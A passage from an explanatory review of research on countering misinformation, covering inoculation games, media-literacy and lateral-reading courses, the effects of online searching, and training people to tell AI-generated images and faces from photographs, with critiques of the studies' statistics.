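Despite its size, the preprint provides the least evidence on inoculation. According to its supplementary tables, the main analysis included 19,260 people, of whom 5,015 had received media-literacy training but only 729 had received inoculation. An extended analysis included 2,711 people who had received inoculation and another 1,466 who had received inoculation with feedback.

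The preprint's handling of ratings is also a problem. The researchers converted every rating to "true" or "false". On scales with an odd number of steps, they treated the middle rating as missing, and they dropped participants with missing ratings. In all, they lost 27.68% of the sample. Trials of *Bad News* use a seven-point scale, so this rule would remove players who gave even one headline a 4, and those players are probably less certain than the rest. Converting the ratings also hides some of the change in the players who remain. A player who lowers a false headline from 3 to 1 has learned something, but the analysis records "false" both times.

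In the same tables, inoculation did less for discernment among people over 30 than among those aged 18 to 29, by a little over 0.2 in d′. The benefit may depend on age, but the analysis included so few inoculated people that this needs a separate test.

The two re-analyses that deal with inoculation alone are easier to reconcile on discernment than their conclusions suggest. If inoculation produces a small gain, most single trials will miss it and a model that combines 33 experiments will find it. The areas under the ROC curve in Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's own results slightly favor a small gain.

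Pooling does not explain the disagreement about suspicion. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found a clear rise in bias in trials with as few as 54 players, and Graham and colleagues found one in new data. Simchon and colleagues found none for games or videos in the developers' experiments. Repeated testing accounts for only a little of the rise in suspicion, since people who played Tetris became slightly more suspicious the second time they rated the posts, but much less than people who played *Bad News*.

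### The developers' part in the evidence

Van der Linden, who co-designed *Bad News*, is an author of the 33-experiment analysis. So is Stephan Lewandowsky, who worked with van der Linden and Roozenbeek on earlier inoculation videos. All 33 experiments came from the developers' research group. Stafford notes that the team registered its analysis in advance and published its data and code, so anyone can check the calculations, though checking them would not reveal a flaw that the experiments share.

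Modirrousta-Galian and Higham declared no conflicts of interest and had no part in designing the two games. However, they have tested their own training, in which people sort true headlines from false ones and get feedback on each answer.

In a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 42,530 participants, Lu and colleagues compared the developers' results with those of other teams. Van der Linden's team reported a smaller fall in belief in misinformation (0.29 standard deviations) than other teams did (0.41), though the difference could be due to chance. Taken at face value, this counts against the suspicion that the developers get unusually good results.

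But the comparison is not reliable. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, checked the meta-analysis against the original studies. They found that at least 11 of the studies behind the result on misinformation, which carried over a third of its weight, should not have been included, eight of them because they measured something else. At least 11 of the studies behind the result on true information had the same kind of fault. Lu and colleagues also took data from the wrong experimental groups in six cases, and in three they estimated sample sizes that were plainly wrong. They counted videos as active inoculation, although viewers contribute nothing to the refutation. The journal published a correction in 2025, but the corrected version still classes videos as active.

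The errors matter beyond one paper because the American Psychological Association's consensus statement cites this meta-analysis. Lu and colleagues' own tests also suggest that researchers left weak results unpublished. When they adjusted for this, the estimated reduction in belief in misinformation shrank from 0.36 to 0.14 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant.

Their estimate for discernment, a gain of 0.20, held up under the same adjustment, but it comes from 12 studies in five papers, and van der Linden is an author of at least four of those papers. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had already re-analysed three of those four and found no gain that they could attribute to the games. The estimate also measures discernment as the gap between average ratings, which Higham and colleagues criticised.

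A newer preprint, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, combines 40 studies with 85,373 participants and reports that inoculation lowers belief in misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations. It cannot settle the dispute because it includes no ratings of true content.

### Judging manipulation and judging truth

Part of the dispute may be about what the test items require of people. Stafford worries that the false items are unrealistic, but the developers can point to trials with more realistic ones. A Royal Society press release, published as Scimex's *Could an online game help to discern fake news from real?*, describes experiments in which *Bad News* made players more resistant to misinformation that had gone viral. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024), in *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups*, found that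 an inoculation game still worked when the misinformation was attributed to a news outlet on the player's own political side. That is a harder test than an unsigned headline, but both results are about resisting false items, and the dispute is about true ones.

Biddlestone and colleagues developed six videos, which had very uneven results. Each participant watched one of them, or a control video about freezer burn, and then rated how manipulative a series of social media posts seemed. Three videos, tested on 1,583 people in Britain, explained polarising language, conspiracy theories and fake experts. The other three, tested on 1,603 people, explained the straw man, "whataboutism" (answering a criticism by accusing somebody else) and moving the goalposts (changing the standard of proof after somebody has met it).

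All six videos made people rate the relevant manipulative posts as more manipulative. Only the two on polarisation and the straw man improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from ordinary ones. The video on moving the goalposts appeared to make people distrust the relevant posts whether or not they contained the fallacy.

The remaining three videos raised detection of manipulative posts without significantly changing how people saw ordinary ones, yet they did not significantly improve discernment. This can happen when people become slightly more suspicious of ordinary posts. That change can be too small to be statistically significant on its own but still cancel part of the gain on manipulative posts.

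These results make it unlikely that all inoculation has the same effect. A fair average of the six might well show better discernment and little added suspicion, as Simchon and colleagues found, but it would still hide a video that did harm. Van der Linden and Roozenbeek published the uneven results, which counts in the developers' favour. However, Biddlestone and colleagues measured discernment from average ratings, so even the two successes would need re-scoring to be comparable with the game trials.

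Their participants were also judging whether content was manipulative, not whether it was true. The developers have a case for testing this. Biddlestone and colleagues cite an estimate that misleading but not false headlines did 46 times more damage to people's willingness to be vaccinated than falsehoods flagged by fact-checkers. If most harm comes from true facts framed misleadingly, people who can spot the framing are better protected than people who can spot only lies.

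*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that skill carries over to judging truth. Across five studies with more than 7,000 participants, the researchers used headlines based on real true and false news, written with and without emotionally manipulative language. A false headline could therefore be calm and a true one overwrought, whereas most inoculation tests do not separate manipulation from falsehood. People inoculated against emotional manipulation became better at recognising it, but not at telling true headlines from false ones.

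The researchers then added an accuracy prompt, a short message that draws people's attention to whether a headline is true. Neither inoculation nor the prompt improved discernment on its own, but the two together did, mainly because people believed more of the true headlines. One likely reason is that inoculation taught people to notice a technique, and the prompt reminded them to consider whether the headline was true.

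The developers have also tried following an inoculation game with exercises in which players judge items and get feedback on their answers. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), including Roozenbeek and van der Linden, found that this improved discernment (*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*). The exercises closely resemble the training that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham favour, so both sides of the dispute now have people practise on genuine items as well as false ones.

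## Media-literacy teaching, from short tips to school courses

Media-literacy training, the other main way of teaching people to judge claims, ranges from a list of tips people can read in a minute or two to courses that last a school term.

### What the lessons teach

The shortest form of media-literacy teaching is a list of warning signs. In April 2017 Facebook put its "Tips to Spot False News", developed with the non-profit First Draft, at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries. According to one tip, if a headline's shocking claims sound unbelievable, they probably are. Readers can apply such rules in seconds, without looking anything up. Students may get longer checklists, such as the CRAAP test, whose initials stand for a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose.

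Both kinds of list keep the reader looking at the item itself. Professional fact-checkers instead soon leave an unfamiliar site and open new browser tabs to find out what others say about it, as Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) explain in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*. The researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew called this lateral reading, and contrasted it with the vertical reading of historians and college students, who tended to stay on the page. Fact-checkers also look over a whole list of search results before clicking on any.

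In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) present a lesson showing how vertical reading, which means judging a source without looking beyond it, can mislead. The teacher first reads the Against Malaria Foundation's website vertically and points out its .com address, plain design and prominent requests for money, all of which might look suspicious. Students then search elsewhere and learn that it is a well-respected charity, which the charity evaluator GiveWell rates as highly cost-effective. The lesson then turns to a tweet by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers, which looks credible because it includes a specific fact and a link. Searching turns up three warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration about illegal health claims for Mercola's products.

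### Checking one image

Brodsky and colleagues tested students with an anonymous post on Imgur, an image-sharing site, that showed a photograph of misshapen flowers that supposedly grew near the Fukushima nuclear plant. Their course taught students a habit and four "moves" for such cases.

Students are taught to treat a strong emotional reaction as a reason to check. If a student sees a photo of a strange flower, examining the petals won't help, because the flower would look the same whatever made it strange. The student could investigate the source, but if the account is anonymous, there is nobody to look up.

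So the student looks for the original with a reverse image search, which takes a picture instead of words and returns other pages that contain it. An earlier copy might name the photographer or give a different place or date.

The student also searches Google News and fact-checking sites for trusted work on the claim. If an unfamiliar site turns up, the student searches for its name with the word "Wikipedia" added, to see who runs it. If none of this helps, the student starts again with different search terms. One participant ran a reverse image search on this picture and reached a page explaining that radiation had not caused the mutation. The claim therefore deserves little trust, even if the photograph is genuine.

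A newly generated image is harder to check by reverse search, because there is no original to find and the search may return only copies of the same post. Searching for trusted coverage is more useful. If the Carlisle Bridge had really broken, the railway operator and local newspapers would soon have said so, though perhaps not in the first hour. Sometimes the right answer is that nobody can tell yet, which is part of what Wineburg and colleagues assess in their photograph task.

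### Facebook's tips in the United States and India

Guess and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, tested Facebook's tips around national elections in the United States and India. They showed the tips, ten in the United States and six in India, to a random part of each sample, then asked everyone to rate the accuracy of actual headlines on a four-point scale. In India they ran one survey online and another face to face in rural Uttar Pradesh, where interviewers read the headlines aloud.

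The table gives the change that the tips produced, in points on that scale.

| Sample | People | False headlines | Mainstream headlines | Gap between them | Gap some weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, online | 4,907 | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| India, online | 3,273 | −0.13 | −0.07 | +0.06 | No measurable effect |
| India, face to face | 3,744 | No measurable effect | No measurable effect | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |

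Guess and colleagues report that the tips improved discernment by 26.5% among Americans and by about 17% among Indians online. These percentages make the changes sound larger than they are. The American figures imply a gap in average ratings of about 0.55 points without the tips and 0.70 with them. The share of people who rated a false headline as accurate fell from 32% to 24% among Americans and from 49% to 44% among Indians online. Higham and colleagues also showed that a gap in average ratings can change when discernment does not.

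Only 66% of the Americans and 28% of the Indians surveyed online correctly answered questions about the tips they had just read. The estimated effect on belief in false headlines was larger among those who answered correctly, at 0.30 points in the United States and 0.47 in India. Facebook users who scrolled past the tips in their feeds presumably gained nothing.

In the two online samples, the tips led Americans to lower their ratings most for headlines that untrained people already found implausible, whereas Indians became slightly more doubtful of all headlines. In rural Uttar Pradesh, only 11% of participants used WhatsApp, compared with 90% of the Indian online sample, so advice about judging online news may have meant little to them. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* found that similar tips lowered belief in both accurate and inaccurate cancer news.

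As the worked example on AI images showed, a lesson that causes even a little extra doubt can increase total errors when false items are rare. To check for this, Guess and colleagues used records of the news sites that some of their American participants visited. They estimated that people would correctly judge 64.6% of the stories they met with the tips and 62.9% without them. The share of all stories that were dubious but believed would fall from 6.1% to 4.9%, or about one fewer mistaken belief for every 80 stories. These estimates apply effects measured in a survey to real reading habits, and part of the estimated gain comes from a small and uncertain rise in trust in the best-known outlets.

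The tips had less encouraging effects on behaviour. They made Americans more willing to share mainstream news and less willing to share "hyperpartisan" stories, which are technically factual but slanted. They did not measurably change willingness to share false news, or visits to false-news or fact-checking sites.

### Lateral reading in the classroom

An hour of teaching does not necessarily achieve more than a page of tips. Badrinathan (2021), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, ran a field experiment with 1,224 people during India's 2019 election and found that giving some of them an hour of in-person training had no overall effect. Other trials in the global South have found gains. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Misinformation Early*, mention gains of 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations from a four-minute video in Côte d'Ivoire, and Guess and colleagues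 found a gain among Indians online. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that every earlier media-literacy trial in the global South found no effect.

Wineburg and colleagues had high-school teachers in one urban American district give six one-hour lessons over three months, as part of a compulsory government course. The 271 students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging whether digital content was credible than 228 students in ordinary classes. Based on an earlier pilot with 441 students, the researchers had chosen to teach fewer strategies and spend more time on lateral reading.

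Brodsky and colleagues studied 230 first-year students at a large public university. Four instructors each taught the lateral-reading course to some of their civics classes and the usual curriculum to others. The course had six class sessions and three online assignments. Students judged four items before the course and four afterwards, some trustworthy and some not, and explained their reasoning. The table shows the share of students who both checked other sources and judged the item correctly after the course.

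| Type of item | Lateral-reading course | Usual civics course |
|---|---|---|
| News story | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Photograph | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Science or medical claim | 24.3% | 0% |
| Message from a campaign or industry group | 14.2% | 1.2% |

These differences are large partly because of the scoring. A student who correctly distrusted the Fukushima photograph only because it looked odd did not count as a success. The table therefore mainly shows how many students took up the method, and is weaker evidence of how much their judgement improved. Even straight after the course, while doing coursework, the average student successfully checked only about one item in four.

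Before the course, the students correctly answered about 74% of the questions on a test of general media knowledge. Yet only 7% of them had checked elsewhere and reached the right answer on even one item. This gap between knowledge and checking fits Pfänder and Altay's suggestion that, since most people can already tell true news from false, it may be more useful to work on their motivation than to teach them to spot false news.

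### The Bihar trial

Students in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, lacked knowledge as well as motivation. In the untrained group, 55% believed that exorcism could cure snake bites.

Amar and colleagues tested a media-literacy course with 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages, working with Jeevika, a state government agency. In about half the villages, chosen at random, students could attend four 90-minute sessions in community libraries, with homework in between, from November 2023 to March 2024. Students in the other villages were offered four sessions of conversational English, so that both groups got the same amount of attention. Families signed up before anybody knew which course their village would get.

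The sessions covered the harm misinformation does, biases in people's thinking and in the media, ways to verify a claim, and how to raise the subject with relatives. In one exercise, a student played a child whose parent had repeated a false claim at dinner. Nearly all the examples were about health.

Several weeks after the last session, researchers visited 12,008 of the students and asked them to judge eight statements, half of them true. The course had covered only two. Discernment was 0.32 standard deviations higher in the villages that had the course, enough to move the median student to the 61st percentile. Students there believed all four false statements less, especially the claim that cow urine cures Covid-19. They also believed the true ones slightly less, though almost everybody still accepted, for example, that smoking causes lung cancer.

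Four months after the course, the researchers telephoned 2,059 students. The gain on health statements was still 0.26 standard deviations. The gain was 0.31 on political stories that had spread during the 2024 election, a subject the course had deliberately avoided. This is the best evidence that students learned a general way of judging claims and did not just memorise facts about health. Their belief in true political stories did not change, which suggests that they had not become more suspicious of everything. One parent or guardian of each student also took part, and those whose children had taken the course judged health claims better by 0.27 standard deviations.

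Students may have gained partly from having unusually good teachers. The researchers recruited the two sets of teachers separately, and those teaching the misinformation course included journalists, professors and fact-checkers. Overall, the course did not make students more likely to choose a newspaper subscription over an entertainment magazine, or to volunteer as a "truth ambassador" who corrects rumours. Boys became more willing to do such things, but girls did not. Amar and colleagues attribute the difference to restrictions on what girls can do in public.

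The trial also offers no direct evidence about synthetic media. The course covered reverse image search, but students judged only statements, and just 11.5% of the students owned a mobile phone.

### How much to trust the pooled results

Huang, Jia and Yu (2024), in *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, combined 49 experiments with 81,155 participants and reported an overall effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Belief in misinformation fell by 0.27 standard deviations, discernment improved by 0.76 and sharing of misinformation fell by 1.04.

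The figure for sharing is hard to believe. It would make the average trained person more careful about sharing misinformation than roughly 85% of untrained people. In the Bihar trial, sharing discernment rose by 0.21 after a whole course, putting the average trained student ahead of about 58% of untrained ones. Guess and colleagues found no clear effect on willingness to share false news. They may have underestimated the effect, since everyone in their survey had just rated the headlines for accuracy, which could have made the untrained group more careful too. But that probably wouldn't hide an effect five times as large as Bihar's.

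Media-literacy teaching could affect sharing more than belief, because people can stop sharing a story without changing their minds about it. But when a pooled average is this far above the results of the biggest trials, small studies with striking results are often pulling it up. Journals are also less likely to publish small studies that find no effect, and van der Linden and colleagues raise the possibility that this has happened with literacy programmes. An effect of about 0.2 on what people say they would share is a safer expectation than 1.04.

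Lu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Media Literacy Intervention Improve Fake News Credibility Assessment?*, pooled 33 studies with 36,256 participants and found that media-literacy interventions improved people's judgment of fake news by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.78). The same team wrote the inoculation meta-analysis in which Loughnan and colleagues found errors. Both media-literacy averages for judging news are well above the 0.32 from Bihar.

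Huang and colleagues also found larger effects from several sessions than from one, and among college students than among adults recruited through online work platforms. These findings may overlap, because students are most likely to take a course with several sessions, and their teachers often set the tests. In Bihar, Amar and colleagues found no effect among students who attended fewer than two sessions, and for most outcomes an effect appeared only with three, but they warn that keener students attended more. No one has settled this by randomly assigning students to shorter and longer versions of the same course. Even the courses in these trials are short by school standards, since Wineburg and colleagues' lessons and the Bihar course each total six hours.

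### When searching makes things worse

Lateral reading works only if the other sites are more reliable than the one the reader started on. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested the effect of simply searching online. In five experiments, they showed Americans popular news articles, some from low-quality outlets, and encouraged or required them to search before judging whether each was true. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. The table gives the change in the share of people who rated the articles as true.

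| Experiment | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles | Searchers against non-searchers | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. New articles | Same people before and after searching | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (may be chance) |
| 3. Articles three to six months old | Same people before and after searching | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4. New articles about Covid-19 | Same people before and after searching | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (may be chance) |
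| 5. New articles, Google search required | Searchers against non-searchers | +10.7 points | +15 points |

In every experiment by Aslett and colleagues, searching made people more likely to believe false articles. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed to "false". It is less clear whether searching made people worse at telling true articles from false ones. In the experiments that compared separate groups, belief in true articles rose by at least as much. Searching raised belief in false articles more than in true ones only when the same people judged before and after searching, and those experiments had no group that judged twice without searching.

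Aslett and colleagues attribute the rise in belief to data voids, topics on which search engines have little reliable material to return. Reputable outlets often ignore a fringe story, fact-checkers never look at most false claims, and unreliable sites copy one another. A reader who searches can then find what looks like independent confirmation.

The fifth experiment supports this explanation. A browser extension recorded people's Google searches and the results they saw. Of those checking a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 15% of those checking a true one. When people pasted in a false article's headline or address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For an article predicting an "engineered famine", searches that included that phrase returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while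 searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did.

Belief in false articles rose among people who saw unreliable results but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. People were not randomly assigned to these groups. Those with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline, and they may also have been easier to convince. The comparison still suggests that lessons should go beyond advice to search and teach readers to describe the event in their own neutral words and to check who runs the sites that seem to agree with the story. The lateral-reading courses teach the second skill, but Aslett and colleagues' participants were told to search and took no course, so their results do not show that lateral reading fails.

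The effect may also depend on the subject. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching than before. But they had doubted the videos from the start, and the fourth experiment by Aslett and colleagues found the opposite for articles about the pandemic.

A search for the event shown in a new piece of synthetic media is likely to return a data void, because the event never happened and nobody has reported on it yet. Accounts that repost the picture can fill that void before a newspaper or fact-checker does.

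### National curricula and PISA 2029

Governments have introduced media-literacy teaching faster than researchers have studied it. Amar and colleagues note that Finland has long taught media literacy in schools, that New Jersey was the first US state to require it from kindergarten, and that Estonia and California have similar efforts. *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2024) reports that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, ran 26 programmes in 59 countries and regions in 2022 and 2023 for a little under $5 million in total.

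A national curriculum could give every child far more than six hours of practice, spread over years, and reach those who would never click on a tip or sign up for a course. Little evidence exists on whether ordinary schools can achieve what the trials did. The Bihar course cost about $4.84 per student, and Amar and colleagues estimate that it could cost under $1 with existing public-school teachers and without the start-up costs. But they had hired their own teachers because those in public schools were overworked and often absent. In The Wire's *Can Media Literacy Help Battle Misinformation*, one of the researchers lists inadequate teacher training among the main barriers, along with a lack of dedicated money and coordinated policy.

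Other outcome data are limited. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a review of school programmes on judging health claims, which generally found short-term gains in knowledge and skills. A review of community programmes on health literacy found only seven studies that met its standards among 1,117 articles. Amar and colleagues mention a six-week course in Nigeria with good results, but they question its sample size and whether students attended. Schoenberger reports in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that the Bihar researchers next plan to compare two ways of teaching the subject in Brazilian public schools.

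The OECD, which runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, plans to test media and AI literacy in 2029. The test would add AI to a subject whose trials have so far mostly used headlines and written claims, and governments that care about their PISA ranking may teach more media literacy as a result. The scores will allow comparisons between countries, but they won't show whether a curriculum caused a country's result, because countries that teach media literacy differ from the others in many ways. A government could measure the effect of its course by introducing it in randomly chosen schools first, as the researchers in Bihar did with villages.

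## Training people to tell AI-generated images from photographs

Perceptual training teaches people to examine the picture itself, whereas lateral reading teaches them to leave it quickly and search for what others know about it. Researchers have tested two methods of perceptual training. One teaches viewers to look for errors, such as a hand with six fingers or a shadow that falls the wrong way. The other teaches them to judge a face as a whole, because AI-generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, more average and more attractive than real ones.

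### Five kinds of error, five lessons

Image generators learn from millions of pictures how things look, but they learn less about how things work, which leads to five kinds of mistakes. Bodies may be wrong, with merged fingers or missing fingernails. People may look too perfect, with glossy skin, windswept hair and the look of a film still. Objects may be unusable and lettering unreadable. Shadows, reflections and perspective may break the laws of physics. The scene may also be implausible for its time or culture.

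Geissler and colleagues compared five ways of training people to spot AI-generated images. One group read tips on these errors as text. Another read the same tips with an AI-generated picture beside each one and a sentence pointing to the error, such as a saucer floating beneath a cup, or a man at a mirror whose reflection brushes its teeth with the wrong arm. A third group played a game with those pictures and had 30 seconds to click on each error for points. The fourth group got no tips, but judged five genuine and five AI-generated images and learned after each answer whether they were right. The fifth read a paragraph on how image generators work.

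After exclusions, 1,112 Americans took part in the first trial and 561 in the repeat. The table shows the percentage of fakes and of genuine images that each group got right.

| Lesson | Fakes, first trial | Genuine, first trial | Fakes, repeat | Genuine, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 84.0 | 68.5 | 83.3 |
| Written tips | 68.8 | 83.0 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| Illustrated tips | 74.3 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
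| Spot-the-error game | 65.7 | 81.4 | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0 | 84.3 | 69.2 | 85.0 |
| How generators work | 64.5 | 84.0 | 71.8 | 80.2 |

Written and illustrated tips helped people catch more fakes in both trials, and the improvement was unlikely to be due to chance. Practice with feedback and the paragraph on how generators work made no significant difference in either trial.

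The game would have looked successful if it had been tested only on fakes. In the repeat trial, its players caught 9 points more of the fakes than people with no lesson, but they also recognised 8.5 points fewer of the genuine images. Their sensitivity (d′) works out at 1.43, against 1.45 for people with no lesson, so the game had made players more suspicious but no better at telling fakes from genuine images.

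For the other lessons, the effect on genuine images is unclear, as it was for illustrated tips in the first trial. In the repeat trial, for example, people who read the written tips scored 5.6 points lower at recognising genuine images, with a 98% confidence interval from a loss of 13.1 points to a gain of 1.9. Geissler and colleagues count this as a sign that the tips did not make people more sceptical, but the data are at least as compatible with a substantial loss.

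Two weeks later, the researchers invited everyone back to judge the 15 images they had not yet seen. In the first trial, none of the lessons still had a statistically significant effect. People who had seen the illustrated tips caught 68.4% of the fakes, against 63.5% for those with no lesson. That 5-point lead may still be real, since a lead of that size is hard to confirm with only the 764 people who returned. In the repeat trial, the lead was 8.6 points (77.5% against 68.9%) and statistically significant. Between a third and two-thirds of the original gain therefore seems to have lasted two weeks. Results on genuine images were again inconclusive in both trials.

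### Thirty-two intelligence analysts

Kamali and colleagues taught the same five kinds of error to US government analysts in a longer lesson. In half an hour, an expert went through 50 AI-generated images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly, along with seven genuine ones. The genuine images had ordinary flaws, such as compression marks and poor focus, to show analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is synthetic. The expert also warned them against relying on any single clue.

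Each analyst judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 after it, spending an average of 27 seconds on each image. Half saw image set A first, and the other half saw set B first.

The paper's reported gains, 9 points overall and 14.2 on genuine images, reflect the difference in difficulty between set A and set B, not the effect of the lesson. Both figures come from a regression term that subtracts one group's change in score from the other's. Since both groups took the lesson, whatever it added to their second scores cancels out. The subtraction counts the difference in difficulty twice, because one group moved from A to B and the other from B to A.

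The researchers wanted the average of the two groups' changes. Based on the paper's numbers, overall accuracy rose by about 5.5 points, from roughly 70% to 75.5%. Accuracy rose by about 8 points on AI-generated images and about 3 on genuine ones.

Other results in the paper agree with the smaller figure. The average gains were 9.2 points for analysts with no digital forensics experience, 5.4 for those with less than a year and 2.0 for those with more, which comes to about 5.5 across three groups of similar size. The error is clear in the result for portraits, where a gain of 39.8 points from the reported starting accuracy of 69.3% would have taken the analysts past 100%.

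The analysts therefore improved mainly on fakes, and a test made up only of fakes would have shown most of the benefit. The corrected result is still good, because sensitivity rose by 0.36, which is unlikely to be chance, and the analysts did not become significantly more inclined to call an image AI-generated. But every analyst took the lesson, so there was no control group to show how much they would have improved just by practising on the first 40 images. The researchers also did not test them again later.

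The analysts' written comments suggest that they learned to look at more of the picture. Before the lesson, many mentioned only a body part or a vague feeling ("fingers", "something looks off"). Afterwards, they wrote more often about objects that could not work, and one observed that "doors don't open unto empty space". But only 11 analysts left comments at both stages, and the researchers used an AI model to sort the comments into categories.

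### Looking for errors in portraits

A close-up portrait contains no hands, shop signs or crowds, so it has fewer places for visible mistakes. Most portrait trials use StyleGAN, a family of image generators from Nvidia. StyleGAN trains one network to produce faces and another to distinguish them from photographs, until the second network can no longer tell the difference. It generates random invented people and does not work from a written description as Midjourney does.

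Chen, Seo and colleagues, in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, gave 237 Americans one of three lessons. The first pointed out errors in earrings and glasses, in skin texture, and where the face meets the background. The second showed participants real faces and then a synthetic face of the same race and sex, and left them to notice the differences. The third combined the two. Participants judged 32 faces before the lesson, 32 after it, and 32 more after a second session of the same kind.

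All three lessons improved detection of fakes about equally. Averaged across the three groups, detection rose from 52.0% to 71.3% after the first session and was 70.0% after the second. Recognition of real faces fell from 64% to 59.2% and then to 56.8%. Combining the two rates gives a d′ of 0.41 before training, 0.79 after one session and 0.70 after two. The first session made people better at telling fake faces from real ones, but also more likely to call a face fake. The second session only made them more suspicious.

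The loss on real faces was worst among people who had started out well and saw only errors. Their recognition of real faces fell from 75.8% to 53.7% over the two sessions, while similarly able people in the other two groups ended at about 70%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of real faces in the error lesson, which left people without examples of what to accept. Geissler and colleagues' results loosely fit this explanation. Their game used only fakes and did harm in the repeat trial, while their practice with feedback included genuine images and did no harm that the trials could detect, though it taught people nothing.

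Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a five-minute lesson that showed six StyleGAN3 faces with labelled errors, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, followed by ten practice faces with feedback. The researchers compared ordinary people with super-recognisers, who score far above average on tests of remembering and matching faces.

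| Group | Fakes caught, untrained | Fakes caught, trained | d′, untrained | d′, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 31% | 51% | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% | 0.02 | 0.74 |

Untrained people had a d′ below zero, meaning that they called real faces fake more often than synthetic ones, an effect psychologists call AI hyperrealism. The lesson raised the share of synthetic faces that ordinary people correctly identified by 20 percentage points, but their discernment only rose to the level of guessing. Part of the gain came from a greater readiness to say "not real", which increased in both groups.

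A second version of the test removed that readiness as a factor by having participants view a real and a synthetic face side by side and pick the synthetic one. Ordinary people scored 42% without the lesson and 48% with it, and super-recognisers scored 54% and 64%. In both versions, the researchers recruited the trained and untrained people for separate experiments, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

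Earlier results with the method are no better. Gray and colleagues describe a trial by Bray and colleagues in which three kinds of advice about StyleGAN-type faces left people at around 60% accuracy, compared with 51% for people given no advice, a difference that chance could explain.

### Judging the whole face

The second method is based on an explanation of why people find synthetic faces more real than real ones. Psychologists often picture faces as points in a space, with the average face at the centre and unusual faces further out. Miller et al. reasoned that a generator tends to reproduce the features most common in its training photographs, so its faces should cluster near the centre. Viewers trust these faces because they match their idea of what a person looks like. Viewers tend to suspect faces that look a little strange, although these are more often real.

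If that is right, people already notice the useful differences but draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) tried to correct that conclusion without explaining the error. Dawel, Mah and colleagues report in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that 45 people in a Canberra laboratory rated about 100 faces for distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The researchers told participants which faces were synthetic but not how these qualities differed between synthetic and real faces, so they had to work that out as they went.

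Everyone then took a test with new faces. In one version, they saw two real faces and one synthetic face and had to pick the synthetic one. Guessing would give 33%. Average accuracy rose from 40% before training to 80% after it, and every participant improved, some to nearly 100%. Confidence also began to match accuracy, so that people were surer of the answers they got right.

A separate group took the test twice without training, which ruled out practice with the test as an explanation for the gain. A laboratory in Canada repeated the training with results as strong as the Australian ones, and an online version worked just as well. The training takes about an hour, far longer than reading a page of tips. Participants always knew that one of the three faces was synthetic, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how often they would reject a real face shown alone. Dawel and colleagues have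 not yet established how long the gain lasts.

The University of Southampton's DISCERN-AI programme teaches similar qualities in 15 to 20 minutes but explains them. According to the university's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), the first part covers clues that mislead people. Viewers assume a well-proportioned, familiar-looking face is human and a memorable one is synthetic, when the reverse is more often true. The second covers clues that people overlook, such as a polished, high-quality image, which points towards AI. The third tells them to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which do not help.

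*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments on the programme, with 661 participants and preregistered hypotheses. The first tested people before and after the programme. The second compared it with an unrelated task. The last two used a shortened version, with one test straight afterwards and another 20 days later. People did worse than chance in every experiment without the programme, but better than chance with it, including after 20 days.

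Doing better than chance is a low bar, and computer models that used the same clues reached 94%, well ahead of the participants. But Tina Seabrooke, one of the researchers, says hits rose and false alarms fell. That is a better result than in the portrait trials that taught people to look for errors in images, where one kind of mistake fell as the other rose. Seabrooke co-wrote the critique of average ratings with Higham, so the team had good reason to check both kinds of mistake.

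### Why the two methods disagree

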